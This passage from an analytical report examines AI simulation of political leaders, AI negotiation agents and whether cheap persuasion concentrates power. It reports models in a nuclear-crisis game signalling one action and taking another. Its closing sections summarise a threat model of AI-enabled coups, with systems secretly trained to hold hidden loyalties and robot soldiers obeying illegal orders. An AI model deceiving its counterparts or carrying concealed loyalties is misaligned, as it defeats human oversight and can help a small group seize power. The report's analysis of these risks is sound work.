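The last row, calculated from data that Moghimifar and colleagues collected, is a rough baseline. A forecaster who copied out the parties' manifestos in those countries would have matched the real agreements slightly better than the simulation matched the Flemish one. The countries, years and AI graders differ, so the comparison can't show that copying would have beaten the simulation in Flanders. But it suggests that most of the simulation's success came from the manifestos and little from the bargaining.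 Van Mulders and colleagues also told the simulation which parties would govern, which is often the main question in a real negotiation.

The simulation did best on education, where 23% of its provisions were fully in the real agreement, and worst on finance and the budget, where 1% were. Many of the provisions missing from the agreement contained invented budgets, percentages, deadlines or institutions. This is a serious weakness for anyone preparing to bargain, because the governing party probably already knows that its partner cares about pensions and wants to learn which retirement age or sum of money would secure a deal.

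### Models and people in wargames

No leader faces enough crises for researchers to score a model's predictions the way they can with a legislator's votes. Researchers can instead compare models with people in a wargame, an exercise in which players act as governments.

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models with groups of students at American universities in four simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. In each round, every group chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second. Random picks would match 17% to 33% of the time, so by the second round the models did little or no better than chance.

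The study's design may explain part of this drop. The students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, whereas the models had to answer for both rounds at once. The models matched the students best on the wildfire, where cooperation made sense, and worst on the Arctic, where governments were competing. They mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and coordination, and rarely reasoned about how to defeat an adversary.

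In other games, models have been much less restrained. Kenneth Payne (2026) had leading models play opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. Solopova and colleagues report that these models signalled one action and took another, reasoned about what their adversary believed and assessed their own strategic abilities. PAXsims' *Simulation and gaming miscellany, 21 September 2026* (2026) points to a related wargame by Dustin League and William Dawson, who had AI players represent two nuclear-armed nations and asked when and why the players escalate to using nuclear weapons.

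The difference may lie mainly in the games. The students' options included summits and phone calls, while a nuclear crisis begins with both sides under threat. If the same kind of model can appear cautious in one game and ruthless in another, a simulated leader's aggression may reflect the scenario more than the leader. Payne's result shows that models can bluff and plan around an opponent, but not that they would bluff when a particular president would.

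Even the students are a weak standard, because they are not heads of government and their choices do not put anyone's life or career at risk. A model that matched the students perfectly could still be wrong about the leaders they were playing.

### Why these models are hard to check

In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 papers published between 2018 and April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 public studies that tested AI on foreign-policy tasks. Seven used games such as Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal. The other five covered military decision aids, wargames, the risk of escalation, bias about territorial disputes, and the balance between interests and ethics in international events. Judging by those subjects, none of the 12 tested whether a model could predict what a named leader would do. The search could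 have missed papers with uninformative abstracts, and Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that governments or their suppliers may have classified tests.

Leaders make too few important decisions to provide much evidence of whether a simulation of them is accurate. Coin tosses would correctly predict at least seven out of ten yes-or-no decisions about one time in six, so a virtual president that got seven right may be no better than chance. Testing the model on past crises adds little, because its training data probably includes how they ended. As with elections, a fair test has to use events that have not happened yet, and few leaders stay in office long enough to face many of them.

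Leaders also hide what they want. The head of the smaller party may swear never to accept a higher retirement age because she means it, or because she hopes to win concessions in return for giving way. Her speeches will contain the same promise either way, so a model built from them could mistake a bluff for a conviction. Secret intelligence may help a government tell the two apart, which is one reason its models could be better than any that academics have tested. But rivals who know someone is modelling them can plant misleading statements.

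Even a successful negotiation may not reveal whether the model was right. If the governing party offers £2 billion for childcare and its partner accepts, the party will not learn whether £1 billion would have been enough. A profile of the partner's leader built from the previous ten years may also be out of date, because she could since have lost a trusted adviser, fallen behind in the polls or decided to retire.

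Pozniak and Sania recommend testing a model on smaller tasks instead of asking whether it is "good" at foreign policy. Researchers could check whether it lists the people with a say in a decision, cites its evidence accurately or detects signs of escalation. They could then compare experts working alone, the model working alone, and the two together. This would show whether the model improves the experts' work, even if nobody can say how well it imitates a president.

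### Unusual leaders and overlooked options

The existing tests give good reason to doubt that a model can accurately simulate an unusual individual. The vote simulations worked largely by placing people in the right party, and they were least accurate for politicians furthest from the centre. When Kreutner and colleagues replaced the real speeches with ones that argued the opposite, simulated members from the political edges changed their votes more often than centrists did, although real politicians on the edges are not known for being easily persuaded.

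A simulated person may also sound right and still make the wrong decision. *ANIMASK* (2026) compared how models acted when playing fictional characters with how they acted without the character description. One character, Isolde Varne, put her own supremacy above any moral restraint. When the description called for forceful action, the model playing her chose a more cautious course, as it did without the description. A model can describe its character accurately in an interview and still decide as it would have without the role, so an analyst who judged a virtual leader only by how well it talked would miss this.

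Defenders of these tools can reply that an inaccurate simulation is still useful if it widens the range of responses people consider. A negotiating team might expect its partner to object to the cost of the pension reform. If the simulation instead produced the objection that the reform would hurt women who had taken years off to raise children, the team could prepare an answer, and would benefit from having considered the objection even if the real leader never raised it.

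This reply is reasonable, but it holds only if the simulation produces ideas the team would not have had. The evidence is mixed. The simulated advisers in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues were often too alike, and the six models in the student wargames agreed with one another slightly more than with the students. Such a tool could narrow a team's thinking by repeatedly giving the same sensible answer. Varying the circumstances, as ARENA does, should help. The best test would compare teams that use a simulated leader with teams that spend the same time with a human expert, and measure which prepare for more of what later happens.

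### False confidence

These models may do the most harm when they are wrong but convincing. Kreutner and colleagues warn that their simulated politicians sometimes gave plausible arguments, with real details from the politician's life, for a position the politician had not taken in the vote. In the Flemish simulation, many of the errors were exact figures and deadlines, which people usually take as a sign that the speaker is well informed.

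Repeating a simulation can make the problem worse. If a simulated president backs down in nine runs out of ten, an adviser might report a 90% chance that the real one will. But all ten runs share any mistake in the profile or the model. Asking another ministry or an ally for a second opinion may not help much. Pozniak and Sania point out that governments relying on the same few suppliers could all make the same error and take each other's agreement as confirmation.

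A wrong prediction matters more when the user can't recover from it. A government that wrongly expects a nuclear-armed rival to back down may not get a second chance. A party that misjudges its coalition partner can try again after the next election, even if it loses a pension reform or, at worst, control of the government.

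## What knowing the other side is worth in a negotiation

The governing party needs to know its coalition partner's reservation value, the worst terms the partner would accept before walking away, to tell whether £2 billion for childcare is more than the partner would insist on. Suppose the partner would settle for £1 billion, and the governing party would pay up to £3 billion to save its pension reform. Any sum in that range is better for both sides than no deal. Negotiators call the range the zone of possible agreement. If the partner's minimum were £4 billion, no sum would be acceptable to both sides.

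A deal at £2 billion splits the gain equally, while a deal at £1 billion gives all of it to the governing party. Each side therefore wants to learn the other's limit and hide its own.

### How information changes the split

Economists often study this with a model in which a seller makes one final offer to a buyer. Suppose the seller has no costs, and the most the buyer would pay is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the price is p, the buyer accepts with probability (100 − p)/100, so the seller expects to earn p(100 − p)/100. The best price for the seller is 50, which half of buyers accept, and the seller earns 25 on average. Buyers who accept value the item at 75 on average, so their average gain is 25. The other half gain nothing, so the average gain across all buyers is 12.5.

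A seller who knows the most the buyer would pay charges that amount. The buyer always accepts and gains nothing, and the seller earns 50 on average.

Partial knowledge can help both sides. Suppose the seller learns only whether the buyer's value is above or below 50. If it is above, the best price is still 50, and the buyer accepts. If it is below, the best price falls to 25, which half of these buyers accept. No buyer pays more than before, and some who would have refused 50 now get a deal. But if the seller learns which quarter of the range the value falls in, the average buyer is worse off than if the seller had known nothing.

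| What the seller knows | Seller expects | Buyer expects | Lost because some deals fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 0 to 100 range | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Which half the value is in | 31.25 | 15.6 | 3.1 |
| Which quarter the value is in | 39.1 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| The exact value | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015) worked out every way that extra information about buyers can split the gains from trade. The seller always earns at least as much as it would by charging everyone one price, buyers never lose, and their combined gains can't exceed the total available. Any split within those limits is possible with the right information. In this example, the buyer's average gain could be anything from 0 to 25. So whether someone loses when a rival has data on them depends on what the data reveal.

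The example lets the seller make the final offer, which matters as much as what the seller knows about the buyer. If the buyer made the final offer, a seller with no costs would have to accept a price near zero, however well it knew the buyer. Coalition partners can usually make a counter-offer, although a budget deadline may leave time for only one more proposal.

The seller's information is also perfectly accurate, unlike most models of real leaders. Suppose the seller's estimate of the buyer's value is 10 too high half the time and 10 too low the other half. A seller who charged the estimate would lose half its sales and earn only about 20, less than it would with no information. Charging 10 less than the estimate would earn about 41. A negotiator with an imperfect model therefore needs to leave a margin for error, which requires knowing roughly how large the errors are.

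### Buying a majority and dividing opponents

In a legislature, a leader can make a different offer to each member. Suppose a leader needs three votes for a bill, and five legislators would support it in return for local projects worth £1 million, £2 million, £3 million, £4 million and £5 million respectively. A leader who knows each legislator's price can buy the three cheapest votes for £6 million. But if the leader knows only the range of prices, and so has to offer everyone the same amount, winning three votes takes an offer of £3 million each, or £9 million in total.

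The saving depends on keeping the offers separate. If the three legislators compared offers, the one getting the least would learn that a colleague was getting three times as much and would probably ask for more. Rivals can also bid, and a leader who has bought only a bare majority loses if the opposition wins back one member. A leader with a well-funded opponent therefore has to pay for spare votes.

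Separate offers can also stop opponents from uniting. Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier (2004) model this in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, a paper on how rulers who enrich themselves at almost everyone's expense stay in power. In their theory, groups must cooperate to remove the ruler. If one group proposes removing the ruler, the ruler taxes that group heavily and uses the money to buy the loyalty of the other group whose help it needs.

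Suppose each of two groups would gain 8 by removing the ruler. If either group proposes a revolt, the ruler offers the other group 9 to stay loyal, and that group does better by accepting. Both groups can foresee this, so neither proposes a revolt, and the ruler stays in power without having to pay the 9. According to the theory, this works best when the ruler has plenty of money from natural resources or foreign aid, and when the opposing groups care mostly about the short term.

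The ruler in this theory knows what each group would accept. A real ruler who can't tell whether the second group wants 9 or 15 must be ready to pay 15 or risk being overthrown. A good counterpart model would reduce the cost of that uncertainty, and might also show which group to approach first. This is conjecture, since nobody seems to have tested whether AI makes it easier to divide opponents.

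### An AI that predicted its rivals

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and have to predict one another's moves. Each turn they negotiate in private, then all move at once, and they can break their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, an AI developed at Meta that negotiated with human players in ordinary English.

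Cicero, Meta's AI for the negotiation game Diplomacy, used the positions on the board and the conversations so far to predict what every other player would do, and updated its plans whenever it sent or received a message. When writing to a player, it considered only moves that player was likely to make or would benefit from making, picked the one that was best for Cicero, and wrote a message to match. In effect, it asked for the most valuable thing the other player would probably agree to. Over 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

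Later games showed that Cicero's success owed little to persuasion. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games in which people knew that some of their opponents were AI. Cicero won 20 of them. The researchers had players enter their planned moves before negotiating, so they could see when a conversation changed someone's mind. People adopted 10.9% of the moves that Cicero tried to persuade them to make and 21.1% of those suggested by other people. In separate games among copies of Cicero, being able to communicate gained a player at most about 0.2 territories on average, while playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

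People marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as deliberate lies, compared with about 2% of their messages to one another. They suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected other people, although it broke its promises less often. The ten-minute negotiating periods may have made trust harder to build.

### Turning knowledge into better terms

An AI can know what the other side wants and still bargain badly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. Each agent had its own randomly chosen priorities. The researchers gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations under each condition. They scored each agent's result from 0 (its walk-away point) to 1 (its ideal deal).

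When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22%. The drop in the seller's score could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the seller gained from knowing more. When only the buyer had the list, its score rose by 0.016, which could also be due to chance.

The agents understood the information, and in their written reasoning they correctly identified most of the other side's main priorities by about halfway through the negotiation. But they often gave the other side what it wanted without asking for anything in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Making the agents name something to ask for with each concession did not help. The main tests used Qwen3-235B, an open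 model from 2025, and today's best models may be better at using what they know.

An AI can also work out the other side's priorities during the talks. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, combined a language model with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Their system starts with a list of possible sets of priorities, h. After seeing a proposed deal d and a remark z, it updates the probability of each set:

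P(h | d, z) ∝ P(d | h) × P(z | h) × P(h)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". For each set of priorities, the system multiplies how likely that set seemed before by how likely the deal and the remark would be if that set were correct.

Suppose a governing party thinks childcare is equally likely to make up 60% or 20% of what its partner cares about. The partner then says childcare is important. The system treats that remark as three times as likely in the first case, so the probability of the first case rises from 50% to 75%. If the partner then makes an offer that would be twice as likely in the first case, the probability rises to about 86%.

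Konishi and colleagues tested the system in simulated talks between six parties about building a sports facility. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six.

| How the agents modelled one another | All six agreed, if only the lead party did this | All six agreed, if every party did this |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, using offers and remarks | 46% | 62% |
| Bayes' rule, using offers only | 45% | 56% |
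| The language model estimated priorities directly | 40% | 32% |

When the parties did not explicitly model one another, all six agreed 37% of the time. Modelling one another could make agreement more likely, but direct guesses by the language model made it less likely when every party relied on them. The system also assumed that the parties' remarks were broadly truthful, but politicians' remarks often are not.

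Both experiments were about priorities, and knowing the other side's priorities mainly helps negotiators find good trades. Neither tested whether an AI could discover the other side's reservation value and push them to that limit, as in the pricing example. Konishi and colleagues leave that to future work.

### When one side has the better negotiator

A stronger model can win better terms even without being given special information about the other side. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), versions of Claude bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each agent interviewed the employee it represented, then posted items and haggled without further human involvement. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel versions of the market, Anthropic randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

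Opus earned about $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it. These differences were substantial because the median price was only $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Participants didn't notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point fairness scale where 4 was perfectly fair, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06.

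Anthropic sells both models, so it has an interest in showing that the more expensive one is worth buying. The result still fits other research. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found large gaps between models in consumer bargaining, and larger Qwen models got better deals than smaller ones as both buyers and sellers. But a better deal doesn't show that a model understood its opponent. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 after several people bid, whereas Haiku asked $40 and got $35, so Opus may have done better only because it started with a higher price.

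*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that, in 15,000 negotiations between five leading models, some models accepted deals that left them worse off and failed to walk away when no profitable deal existed. An agent that doesn't stick to its own limit would gain little from knowing the other side's.

An agent's instructions can also affect how well it negotiates. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job. Friendly agents got worse terms in the deals they reached, but they reached more deals and so earned more overall in negotiations that covered several issues. Forceful agents got better terms when they reached a deal.

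The most successful all-round agent prepared by working out its goals, its walk-away point and what the other side probably wanted. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, won more value for itself than 93% of agents, and left its opponents unusually satisfied. Another agent, which tricked opposing agents into revealing their positions, won the most value of all but ranked in the bottom 4% for opponents' satisfaction. That would be a serious drawback for a governing party that has to work with its partner for another four years.

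In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. The employees had mostly given a sentence or two about style in an interview of less than ten minutes, while the competitors had days to test and revise their instructions. A party with a weaker model might therefore make up some of the disadvantage by working longer on its instructions.

### How the other side can defend itself

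The simplest defence is to reveal less. If the buyer in the pricing example keeps the seller from learning anything, the seller can't earn more than 25 on average. But complete secrecy hurts buyers with values below 50, who would benefit if the seller knew their values were below 50. The buyer would like to reveal a little and hide the rest, which is difficult when the seller can use a model to infer more from each disclosure.

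A buyer could go further and bluff. If a buyer who values the item at 80 convinced the seller that the value was below 50, the buyer would pay 25 instead of 50. Sellers who know this will ignore claims that buyers can't prove, including honest ones, and both sides then lose the benefits of partial information. In politics, a leader who bluffs also risks losing a deal that she would have accepted.

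A binding commitment can turn an accurate model to the other side's advantage. Suppose the smaller party's members vote to reject any coalition deal with less than £2 billion for childcare. Their leader can no longer accept £1 billion, even if she wants to. The governing party's model may predict this perfectly, but the party learns only that it has to pay £2 billion.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives a mathematical example of this reversal. Without simulation, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1. If the first player can simulate the second, the second can choose a tougher strategy, knowing that the first will see it and give way. The second player then gets 2, and the first gets 1 minus the cost of the simulation. But commitments are dangerous if both sides make them. If the governing party had already promised its own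 members to spend no more than £1.5 billion, there would be no deal.

Unpredictability can also help the side being simulated. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) distinguishes simulations that reveal exactly what someone will do from those that reveal only the probabilities. If a player in a guessing game chooses at random, an opponent with the first kind of simulation wins every time, while an opponent with the second kind gains no advantage. A simulation of a human leader can at best reveal probabilities.

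In the coalition talks, the governing party would pay up to £3 billion and its partner would settle for £1 billion. If the partner is sure to accept £1 billion, offering that amount gains the governing party £2 billion. But if the partner would refuse any offer below £2 billion slightly more than half the time, offering £1 billion gains the governing party slightly less than £1 billion on average. It then does better by offering £2 billion, which gains it £1 billion. This defence works only if the governing party believes that its partner would walk away from an acceptable deal.

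A party can also negotiate through an AI agent of its own. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,049 games among fifteen agents. In each game, one agent tried to raise money for a cause, and the other had $100 and instructions to keep as much as possible. The identity of the agent holding the money explained 47% of the variation in how much it gave away, and the identity of the agent asking explained 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%.

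The agents that lost least usually refused the first request. Training could teach this habit or remove it. After the researchers trained a small model to imitate two agents that never lost, the share of its money that it gave away fell from 95% to 1%. For another model, the share rose from 12% to 84% after training on conversations in which the AI was always the persuader. A party that trained a chatbot to win over voters could therefore make a mistake if it also used it to negotiate its budget.

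This is good evidence that the defender's choice of agent matters, but the game made defending unusually easy. The agent with the money had nothing to gain from a deal, so it could succeed by refusing everything. A coalition partner that refused everything would get no childcare money.

### When both sides have a good model

When two parties divide a fixed sum, one side's gain is the other's loss, so equally good models of each other can't give both an advantage. The shares can still be unequal. If the buyer and seller both know everything, a seller who makes the final offer takes all the gain. Good models on both sides remove the advantage of knowing more, but not advantages from deadlines, money or having other partners to turn to.

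Models that are good at reaching deals may still differ in how much they gain from them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) paired leading models from different companies in negotiations between buyers and suppliers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro always reached a deal and lost only about 1.25 percentage points of efficiency, but the gains were split very unevenly across the different pairs of models.

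When two sides each have a good model of the other, those models are more useful if there are several issues to trade. Suppose the governing party values getting its way on pensions at 8 and on childcare at 3, and its partner has the opposite values. Each gains 5.5 if they meet halfway on both issues, but 8 if each gives way on the issue it cares about less. People who hide their priorities for fear of exploitation can easily miss such a trade. The simulated talks about the sports facility suggest that AI could help, since full agreement was most common when all six parties modelled one another. In the car negotiations, telling each side the other's priorities raised their combined score from 1.096 to 1.148, but the buyer got all of that gain.

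Simulation can also create trust. In an example by Kovařík and colleagues, Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000, but the company could instead instruct it to steal everything. Without a way to check, Alice refuses and nobody gains. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and see what it will do, there is a stable outcome in which she checks five times out of six and the company cheats 7% of the time. On average, Alice then gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

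This works because Alice can run the AI's actual code. Nobody can do that with a party leader, so a junior coalition partner can't use simulation to find out whether the governing party will keep its promises after the pension vote. It could work if both parties let AI agents negotiate or carry out parts of the deal, and each could inspect the other's agent. Kovařík and colleagues also show that simulation can hurt both sides when their cooperation depends on privacy. For example, a leader might explore a compromise only if her own members can't find out about it too early.

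A deal that suits both parties may still be bad for people who aren't part of the negotiation. The governing party and its partner could agree to protect current pensioners, fund childcare and make younger workers pay for both. Better models would help them find that deal sooner and work out how much they could make younger workers pay before those workers organised against it.

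## Whether cheaper persuasion would concentrate power

A governing party that persuades the public to support its pension reform gains only that one law. To concentrate power, it would also have to stop its rivals from winning the public back, and cheaper persuasion helps those rivals as well.

### A government that can buy support

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) presents a mathematical model of an "elite", meaning whoever governs, that can pay to change public opinion. Let p be the share of the public that supports a policy, such as a higher retirement age. The policy goes ahead if p is above one half and fails if p is below it. At exactly one half, the elite decides. Getting its way is worth H to the elite. Changing public support by x, in either direction, costs c(x), which grows faster than x because changing a whole country's mind is much harder than changing a few people's.

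The largest shift worth paying for, Δ, costs exactly what the policy is worth, H, so c(Δ) = H. Suppose H = 1 and c(x) = kx², where k measures how expensive persuasion is. If k = 25, then Δ = 0.2, because 25 × 0.2² = 1. The government would pay to change the minds of up to 20% of the public.

Now suppose that 35% of the public supports the higher retirement age, and that the government is in its final term and has no reason to think ahead. Raising support to one half takes a shift of 0.15, which costs 25 × 0.15², or about 0.56. The policy is worth 1 to the government, so it makes the shift. It stops at one half because more support would add cost and change nothing. If k = 100, the same shift would cost 2.25, so the government leaves opinion alone and gives up the policy.

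### Why a government might want a divided public

A government with more terms ahead of it may not know what it will want later. It might raise the retirement age now and want to lower it in five years to make room for younger workers. A large majority in favor of the higher age could then become an obstacle.

Suppose k is 25, 65% of the public supports the higher retirement age, and the government supports it too. There is an even chance that the government will want the opposite next term, when shifting the majority would cost 0.56. If it does nothing now, its expected cost is therefore 0.28. If it spends 0.06 now to lower support to 60%, the policy still passes, and the expected cost next term falls to about 0.13. The total is 0.19, so the government does better by weakening support for its own policy. At k = 100, it would leave the 65% majority alone.

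Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this model never moves opinion away from an even split. Once opinion is evenly split, even an elite that governs for ever keeps it that way, because the elite can then get whatever it wants at no cost. The pull towards an even split is stronger when the elite is patient or has more at stake, and cheaper persuasion speeds up the movement. Better forecasting often weakens the pull, because an elite that is confident it will still want the same policy next year has less need to be able to change it.

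Polarisation here means only that the public is close to evenly split. A country divided in half over the retirement age counts as fully polarised even if both sides are civil, so the model does not predict that citizens will come to hate each other.

The single elite also never faces an election. A real democratic government would hesitate to spend money making its own programme less popular, because it needs the votes of the programme's supporters to stay in office. The result therefore applies better to a one-party state that still needs public consent than to a government that could be voted out.

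### What changes when a rival takes over

Kunievsky then adds a second elite that always wants the opposite policy, and the two take turns in office. The second elite will overturn a majority if doing so takes a shift in support smaller than Δ. The first can therefore protect its preferred outcome by building a majority too large for its rival to overturn. It moves support for the policy to one half plus Δ if it wants the policy to pass, or to one half minus Δ if it wants the policy to fail.

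At k = 25, that means 70% support. Lowering support to one half would cost the rival 25 × 0.2² = 1, which is the policy's full value, so the rival doesn't try. Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock". The protection is partial because each side's aims can change, and the policy may suit the rival better by the time the rival takes office.

Building such a majority makes sense mainly for a government that is already well ahead. Suppose again that there is an even chance that the government will want the same policy next term. Keeping the policy is then worth 0.5 on average. Raising support to 70% is therefore worthwhile from 60%, where it costs 0.25, but not from 55%, where it costs 0.56.

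Cheaper persuasion raises the majority that a government needs:

| Cost of persuasion (k) | Largest shift worth paying for (Δ) | Cost of moving support from 35% to 50% | Majority a rival won't overturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points | 2.25, so not worth it | 60% |
| 25 | 20 points | 0.56 | 70% |
| 6.25 | 40 points | 0.14 | 90% |
| 4 | 50 points | 0.09 | 100% |
| 2 | 71 points | 0.05 | None |

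If k is below 4, no safe majority exists, because it would have to be larger than the whole population. Even a government with unanimous support could lose it to its successor. In Kunievsky's simulations of 600 periods, opinion then settles at an even split, because neither side can deter the other and both want to be able to act cheaply when they next hold power. When persuasion is expensive, opinion mostly stays where it is, and large majorities can last.

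In this model, then, cheap persuasion for both sides makes it harder for either to entrench its policies. The parties still take turns in office, but voters' existing opinions hardly restrain whichever one is in power. At k = 100, a government that only 35% of people agree with has to give up, but at k = 2 it can get its way by spending a twentieth of what the policy is worth.

### What the model assumes

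The model can't show whether persuasion would let one side stay in office, because the two elites alternate on a fixed schedule whatever the public thinks. The model also assumes that majority rule always survives and that a government that fails to win a majority accepts the result.

The model also assumes that persuasion works, that its price is known, and that its effects last until someone pays to reverse them. In experiments, most of the effect of a conversation with a chatbot wore off within months. If opinion drifted back in the same way, a government would have to keep paying to maintain its 70%. In the model, the public never notices or resents the persuasion, and only the side in office can persuade anyone, whereas real oppositions campaign all the time. Nobody has measured k, so the model can't show whether a given country is nearer to 100 or to 4.

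For power concentration, the most important assumption is that both elites pay the same price for persuasion. Kunievsky doesn't examine unequal prices, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose k is 4 for the government and 100 for its rival. The rival won't overturn a majority of 60% or more, and the government can raise support from 35% to 60% at a cost of 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If k were 4 for both, the government would need unanimous support to be safe, which would cost 1.69. Cheap persuasion therefore protects a government only if its rivals don't have it too.

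### Doing without human supporters

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about how a small group could gain an advantage of this kind and use it to take over a country. It starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can stall or leak. The report describes three ways in which a takeover could become easier with AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking.

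A leader could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader. In one of the report's scenarios, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. The robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state but aren't taught which comes first, so they sometimes follow illegal orders. A leader wouldn't have to automate the whole army. The report argues that a small force can succeed if it keeps the rest of the military from intervening. In 1967, 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin.

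AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company might secretly have its AI systems train their successors to serve him, and those successors could later design software for the government or the army. This would be very difficult today. Researchers have trained models to deceive people about their intentions, but the report calls this deception basic and easy to discover. In the 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson adds that a company might never be sure it had escaped detection, because someone could test a stored copy of the model with better tools five years later.

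The third risk is exclusive access, in which only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. This could happen if rising costs or government centralisation leave only one or two leading developers, or if a few executives or officials keep the best models for themselves. According to the report, companies will probably withhold their most dangerous capabilities for good reasons, such as safety. In 2026 Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release because of its hacking ability. It gave access to selected partners, including Apple and Google, so they could strengthen their defences. That was probably sensible, but it left a private company to decide who could use the model.

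Company leaders and heads of state would face different obstacles. Company leaders have exclusive access to their newest models by default, but they would have to hide any loyalty to themselves that they built into systems for the army. A head of state would have to take control of AI development to get exclusive access, but could openly demand loyal military AI on the grounds that soldiers already answer to the commander-in-chief.

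### The part that persuasion and planning play

In the report's scenario of an elected leader who dismantles a democracy, exclusive access to AI helps the leader's party win by landslides. The leader then uses AI to monitor the public and prosecute selected opponents, stages a cyberattack, and blames it on a foreign power to justify emergency rule. The party wins elections through persuasion, but the surveillance, prosecutions and emergency powers keep the opposition from recovering. The report sets aside the possibility of AI so persuasive that people would hand over the government, and takes no position on how plausible that is.

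Such a leader might gain more from good planning than from good speeches. Planning includes working out which court to weaken first, which allies to win over and which legal loophole will hold up. Davidson expects AI to become good at this later than at persuasion. Models learn from enormous numbers of written conversations, which show what persuades people. The results of a political strategy take much longer to appear, and it is hard to tell which decision caused them. The simulated coalition talks described earlier give this view some support, because they were poor predictors of real agreements. However, the models in those simulations were weaker than today's best.

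Replacing human supporters may matter more than either. Davidson told AXRP that loyal AI in the army could be enough for a takeover without any brilliant strategy, but that it is "a lot less clear" that exclusive access alone would be. He thinks the most obvious way to use exclusive access would be to get advice on installing loyal AI in the army and government.

There are two good reasons to agree with him. Leaders who need human supporters have to keep offering them a cause they can believe in, and can't go much further than those supporters will tolerate. Better persuasion lets leaders go further, but leaders who replace their supporters no longer face that limit.

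Replacing officials with AI would also be harder for rivals to counter than AI persuasion. If the governing party uses a chatbot to argue for the pension reform, the opposition can use one to argue against it. If the government staffs the pensions office with AI that obeys only the prime minister, the opposition can use its own AI to expose abuses, but that AI has no authority to approve pensions.

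The report also compares AI to oil. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable, because they depend less on taxing their citizens. A government that got most of its income from AI companies might likewise have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous. That would reduce the public's power even if nobody persuaded or replaced anyone.

The historical part of this argument, that rulers need cooperation, is well supported. The rest is conjecture about technology that is not yet in use, such as armies of autonomous robots and ministries run by AI. Davidson also sees serious obstacles. An army would use hundreds of different AI systems, some checked by people who already look for foreign spies, and it might be impossible for one company to secretly control them all. AI persuasion is a smaller threat, but parties and governments can already use it.

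### When rival persuasion cancels out

If both sides use equally persuasive chatbots and reach the same number of people, their efforts roughly cancel out. Suppose each party talks to 2% of voters and shifts the vote among them by 10 points. Each moves the national vote by 0.2 points in its own direction, so neither gains.

The size of the audience matters more here than the quality of the model, as Tappin argued about exposure. If one party's chatbot were half as persuasive as the other's, the party with the better chatbot would gain 0.1 points. If the chatbots were equally persuasive but one party reached 10% of voters, that party would gain 0.8 points.

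Cheap tools can help a challenger reach as many people as its rivals, at least where money was the obstacle. Suppose that 2 million voters are willing to discuss politics, and that a conversation costs £10 with a paid canvasser and 10 pence with a chatbot. A large party with £10 million could pay canvassers to reach half of these voters, and a small one with £1 million could reach 5%. With chatbots, either could afford to reach all of them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest that cheap, persuasive AI could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. But they also expect that the companies, campaigns and states with the most resources may be best placed to get and use the most capable systems.

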